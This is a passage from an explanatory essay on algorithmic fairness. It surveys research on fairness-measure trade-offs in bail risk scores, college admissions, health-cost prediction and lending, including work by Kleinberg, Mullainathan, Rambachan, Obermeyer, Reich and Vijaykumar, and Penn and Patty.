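With a single threshold, the court would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants with no new violent arrest, it would detain 32% and 14%. Equalizing these false positive rates would increase violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%, and 14% of the people detained would be low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. Equalizing overall detention rates instead would increase violent crime by an estimated 9%, and 17% of the people detained would be low-risk.

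These are relative increases, and they depend on the detention rate and on the assumption that courts follow the rule exactly. They also leave out long-term effects, such as what jail does to a defendant's family or job. Still, the choice of outcome makes them harder to dismiss as a product of biased policing, since research cited by Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that the racial makeup of people arrested for violent crimes matched victims' reports.

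The researchers did not conclude that safety should always take priority. They noted that American courts would probably apply their strictest constitutional test to thresholds that differ by race, though Hellman thinks the law restricts the use of race in algorithms less than many designers assume. The researchers also suggested ways to reduce the harm while keeping a single threshold, such as collecting better data, detaining fewer people overall, or replacing jail with community supervision.

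### Changing what a high score leads to

This last suggestion is close to a third view, which puts less weight on choosing the right measure. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argued in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that courts should not treat high risk as a reason for blame. As Raghavan explains her proposal, a high score should be a sign that someone needs support.

If a higher-risk label in Chouldechova's model brought help instead of jail, a false positive would mean that someone received help they didn't need. Black defendants would then no longer be harmed by their higher false positive rate. The theorem would still apply, but false negatives would be the more serious mistake. Among defendants who were later rearrested, 48% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants would miss out on help under the Broward labels.

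Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues for a broader change. He says the conflict seems inescapable because researchers study one decision at a time and take everything around it as fixed. His alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", is to identify the injustices behind the different base rates and look for reforms that would reduce them, with or without an algorithm. This avoids the theorem's conditions only if the reforms narrow the difference in base rates or make courts rely less on predicted risk. Courts still need a rule for bail decisions in the meantime, and Green accepts that deciding which reforms to pursue is politically contested.

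The conflict between fairness measures also arises when a judge estimates risk without a score, and the judge may add biases of their own. In a 2019 study of bail in Kentucky, Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation against cash bail when the defendant was black. Some opponents of risk scores have nevertheless used the theorem to argue for abandoning them. Raghavan describes a brief to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court that cited this conflict as a reason not to use risk assessment in Philadelphia's bail system.

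## How did Mullainathan and his co-authors respond to the conflict?

In 2016 Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan neither called for abandoning risk scores nor recommended one of the three conditions over the others. Kleinberg and Mullainathan took a position two years later in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), written with the economists Jens Ludwig and Ashesh Rambachan. They argued that someone who wants fairer results should leave the score unchanged and change how they use it, for example by setting a different threshold for each group.

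### Accurate scores, different thresholds

Suppose a college with a fixed number of places wants students who will get good grades, but also wants to admit more black students. However many black and white students it admits, it will want those in each group who are likely to get the best grades, so it needs the most accurate ranking it can get within each group. Withholding information from the algorithm, or altering the scores to satisfy a fairness condition, tends to make that ranking worse. The college can instead get the mix it wants by lowering the admission threshold for black students.

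In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) formalized the argument. They measure social welfare by multiplying each admitted person's outcome by a weight for that person's group, then adding up the results. With limited places, the best policy is to admit people whose weighted prediction exceeds a common cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.6 and the weights are 1 for white students and 1.25 for black students, a white student needs a predicted outcome above 0.6 and a black student needs one above 0.48. A college that cared only about grades would use the same predictions but apply a single threshold to everyone.

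Computer scientists usually treat fairness as a constraint and look for the most accurate score that satisfies it. Rambachan and colleagues instead treat it as a preference about outcomes, such as who gets a place or who goes to jail, which a decision-maker can weigh against other goals. On this view, a score doesn't have to satisfy the balance conditions. The most accurate score that uses group membership is calibrated within groups, so the approach in effect keeps calibration and gives up balance.

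### Why hiding race can backfire

The argument also counts against the popular remedy of keeping race out of the data. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, written with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) imagine a city where black and white residents commit crimes at the same rate, but half of the arrests of black residents are false. An algorithm predicts who will miss a court date, partly from earlier arrests. Without data on race, it has to treat every arrest alike, so it predicts a higher risk for black defendants. With data on race, it can give less weight to black defendants' arrests, and the difference in predicted risk disappears.

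Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan looked for this effect in a national study that followed American students from eighth grade, in 1988, into their mid-twenties. Their sample was 4,274 white and 469 black students who had attended a four-year college. From high-school grades, test scores and other records, they predicted whether a student's college grade point average would fall below 2.75. It did for 18% of the white students and 31% of the black students. They then simulated a college that admits half the sample.

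They compared three models. The first had no data on race, the second adjusted the high-school records so that black and white students had the same averages, and the third used race as an input. For each model, they ranked black and white students separately and varied how many of each the college admitted. When 14% of the admitted students had a low average, the black share of the class was 7% with the race-blind model, 11% with the adjusted records and 19% with the model that used race.

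The difference arises because high-school results predicted college grades differently for black and white students. The race-blind model had to fit a single relationship to both groups, so it rated some black students as very likely to get low grades when the race-aware model correctly placed them in the lowest-risk tenth.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Half of the sample is about 2,370 places, and 19% of those is about 450, nearly all of the 469 black students in the data. If the simulation counted each student once, the models could hardly have differed in which black students they admitted at that point.

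The researchers also expect more accurate predictions to benefit disadvantaged groups directly. In a separate study, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and others used five years of New York City cases to predict which defendants would miss a court date. They estimated that if judges followed the model, they could jail 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. Black and Hispanic defendants make up about nine in ten of the city's jail inmates, so they would gain the most, whichever fairness condition the score violated.

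### Where a difference in predictions comes from

An accurate score can still do harm if it predicts the wrong outcome. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, therefore split the difference between two groups' average predictions into three parts:

difference in predictions = difference in base rates + difference in measurement error + difference in estimation error.

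The base rates in this equation refer to the outcome that matters, such as new crimes. Measurement error is the gap between that outcome and the one in the data, such as new arrests. Estimation error is the gap between a group's average prediction and its true average for the measured outcome.

Suppose 40% of group 1 and 35% of group 2 commit a new crime, the police arrest 32% and 22%, and a model predicts arrest rates of 35% and 22%. The predictions differ by 13 percentage points. The difference in base rates accounts for 5 of those points, measurement error for 5 (arrests fall short of crime by 8 points in group 1 and 13 in group 2), and estimation error for 3.

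The algorithm's designer can reduce estimation error with better training data, and measurement error with a better measure of the outcome. The remaining 5 points reflect the groups' circumstances, which only policies outside the algorithm can change. The theorem applies to whatever outcome the score predicts, so predicting crimes instead of arrests would ease the conflict but not end it, because the difference in base rates would fall from 10 points to 5.

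Past discrimination can even make a score favour the group that was discriminated against. For example, judges may release black defendants only if they are safer than the white defendants they release. Records of missed court dates exist only for defendants who were released, so a model trained on these records will rate black defendants as relatively safe. As Rambachan and colleagues report, Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proved in 2019 that this happens under fairly general conditions. The more the judges discriminate against a group, the more the model favours it. But this effect depends on missing records, and it does not correct for police arresting black people too often.

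### A health score that predicted cost

Mullainathan and three other researchers found a case in which the choice of which outcome to predict caused most of the harm. Their paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), studied a commercial score that American health systems used for millions of patients. The score was meant to identify the sickest people so that they could be offered extra help coordinating their care. However, it predicted how much a patient's care would cost, not how ill the patient was.

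The researchers compared the health of black and white patients who had the same score. The black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The reason was that the health system spends less on black patients, partly because they have less access to care. The researchers estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

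A calibration test can miss this problem. Suppose a health system spends $1,250 per illness on white patients but only $1,000 per illness on black patients. Among patients with a predicted cost of $5,000, the white patients have four illnesses and the black patients have five. If both groups cost $5,000 on average, the score is perfectly calibrated for cost, yet it ranks a black patient with five illnesses no higher than a white patient with four. The test that Flores and colleagues ran on COMPAS can miss the same problem, because it compared the scores with arrests.

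Adjusting thresholds alone is a poor remedy for this, since the score also misranks patients within each group whenever cost and illness diverge. Choosing a better outcome for the score to predict helps more. According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, the bias fell by 84% when the researchers stopped relying on future cost alone.

### Simple scores and secret scores

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, proved that simplifying a score makes it less fair as well as less accurate. Designers often simplify scores so that people can understand them, and hope that this will also make them fairer. In the paper's model, applicants with the same features are equally qualified whatever their group, but fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the features that matter. A simple score ignores some features and gives everyone who matches on the rest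 the same average value.

For any such score, there is a more complex one that admits better-qualified applicants and more members of the disadvantaged group. In the proof, Kleinberg and Mullainathan look for a set of disadvantaged applicants who are more qualified than the average they were given, or a set of advantaged applicants who are less qualified than theirs. At least one such set always exists, and giving it a separate score improves both accuracy and equity.

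Simplifying also creates a reason to discriminate. If a college stops reading essays, disadvantaged students with excellent essays lose a chance to show their ability. If strong essays are also rarer in the disadvantaged group, because its schools have less money, group membership now helps predict the quality of the unread essay. A college that cares only about accuracy would then mark disadvantaged applicants down for belonging to that group.

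This complicates the case for race-aware scores. Using race helped black students in the admissions test because the same high-school record meant something different for them than for white students. In the essay example, using group membership makes the score more accurate but hurts the disadvantaged group, and the college would have to compensate by lowering the threshold for that group.

The threshold approach also assumes that the decision maker wants fair results. Rambachan and colleagues considered a market in which some employers want to discriminate and a regulator can't tell which. Letting employers use many characteristics improves their predictions of performance, but it also lets prejudiced employers choose characteristics that screen out the group they dislike. The researchers propose an "algorithmic audit", in which firms disclose their data, training procedure and decision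 rule. With this information, the regulator can let firms use any characteristic that predicts performance, including group membership, and require firms with the same predictions to make the same decisions, which reduces discrimination to zero in the model.

That result depends on strong assumptions, including that people with the same characteristics perform equally well on average in both groups. Still, such a rule would have changed the dispute over COMPAS, because Northpointe would have had to disclose its formula.

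### Limits of the approach

Even with fairer thresholds, the impossibility theorems still apply to the decision process as a whole, as Raghavan wrote in 2024. The approach makes the choice between fairness conditions explicit and gives it to the person who decides.

American law is a more practical obstacle. The approach may use race twice, in the prediction and in the threshold. In 2019 Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to be very uncomfortable with any explicit use of race, but thought this discomfort might be a mistake when applied to algorithms. At the time, the Supreme Court still let colleges consider race to promote diversity. It ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, so an American college probably could not use the method that did best in the simulation.

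A law review article, *Race-Aware Algorithms*, reports broad agreement that removing race from an algorithm's inputs doesn't prevent discriminatory effects and makes them harder to detect. In *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024), researchers trained the same kind of ranking model many times on random resamples of the same applicants. Under any one policy, at most 9% of applicants were always in the top 20%, and removing data on race made the results more arbitrary for most applicants.

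Mullainathan and his co-authors also concede that their result requires agreement on which outcome matters. The result can still hold when the data are biased, but only if the decision-maker knows how the measured outcome relates to the one that matters. The users of the health score evidently did not know this. In other cases, people disagree about what matters. Rambachan and colleagues note that cost may have been the right outcome for hospitals and insurers, though not for society. For bail, it is unclear whether a court should consider only new crimes and missed court dates, or also how jail affects defendants.

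### A calibrated score with equal error rates

Reich and Vijaykumar took the opposite route and changed the score while keeping a single threshold. Their method requires calibration of the scores but equal error rates only of the labels, which is a weaker demand than balance. This example has 100 people in each group and a threshold of 0.5:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
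| High score | 0.75 (40 people, 30 positive) | 0.67 (36 people, 24 positive) |
| Low score | 0.33 (60 people, 20 positive) | 0.25 (64 people, 16 positive) |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| Average score, positive class | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Average score, negative class | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Both scores are calibrated, and the error rates are equal. The balance conditions fail, as the theorem requires, and so does predictive parity.

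Reich and Vijaykumar proved that this is possible whenever labels with equal error rates meet two requirements in each group. The share of positives among people labelled high risk must be at or above the threshold, and the share among people labelled low risk must be below it. Better data make these requirements easier to meet. When Reich and Vijaykumar converted COMPAS scores to probabilities and used a threshold of 0.54, they removed the racial difference in error rates and kept the scores calibrated.

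They also tested the method on a survey with more than 1,800 facts about each person, predicting who would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. With the most accurate score, a simulated lender approved 80% of creditworthy applicants with more education and 66% of those with less. With the adjusted score, it approved 73% of both groups, and its losses rose by about 3%. When the researchers instead removed sensitive features from the data, it approved 60% and 52%, and its losses were 14% higher than with the most accurate score. This supports Mullainathan's case against hiding information.

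But the method works only if the decision-maker uses a threshold at or close to the expected one. In the example above, a judge who detained only people who scored above 0.7 would detain 40 people in group 1 and nobody in group 2. Raghavan points out that judges may not be allowed to apply a score so mechanically. The method also moves the use of race from the threshold into the score, since it adjusts each group's scores separately and partly at random. As a result, some people get a less accurate score than the data would allow.

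### Different stakes for the same label

The theorem makes an exception for equal base rates, and Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, tried to bring that exception about. In their model, people choose whether to comply with a rule, knowing that an algorithm will judge them imperfectly. A favourable label is worth r more to them than an unfavourable one, and r is what Penn and Patty call the stakes. A person complies if

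cost of complying ≤ r × (chance of a favourable label if they comply − chance if they don't).

An institution can therefore increase a group's rate of compliance by raising the stakes for that group. Penn and Patty first equalize the error rates by making some labels partly random, then set the stakes so that both groups comply at the same rate. The groups then have equal base rates and equal error rates, so their predictive values are equal too.

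In one of their examples, complying is harder for group Y than for group X. Without incentives, 50% of X and 16% of Y comply. The institution can raise Y's rate to 50% by giving Y higher stakes and X none, so that the label makes no difference to members of X. Both groups could have positive stakes, but Y's would still have to be higher to equalize the rates.

Whether equal stakes can work depends on how costs vary within each group. If costs are higher throughout one group, the stakes must differ. In a second example, some members of X have very high costs, and large enough equal stakes bring both groups to 84% compliance. In a third, the only equal stakes that work reward people for breaking the rule, and compliance falls to 16% in both groups.

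Penn and Patty present the scheme to expose the trade-off, not to recommend it. It would suit tax compliance better than a score based on criminal history, because nobody can change their past in response to a label. The stakes are only the difference between two outcomes, so an institution can raise them by rewarding the favourable label or punishing the unfavourable one more harshly. In a bail system, the group that finds it harder to stay out of trouble could face longer detention for the same high-risk label.
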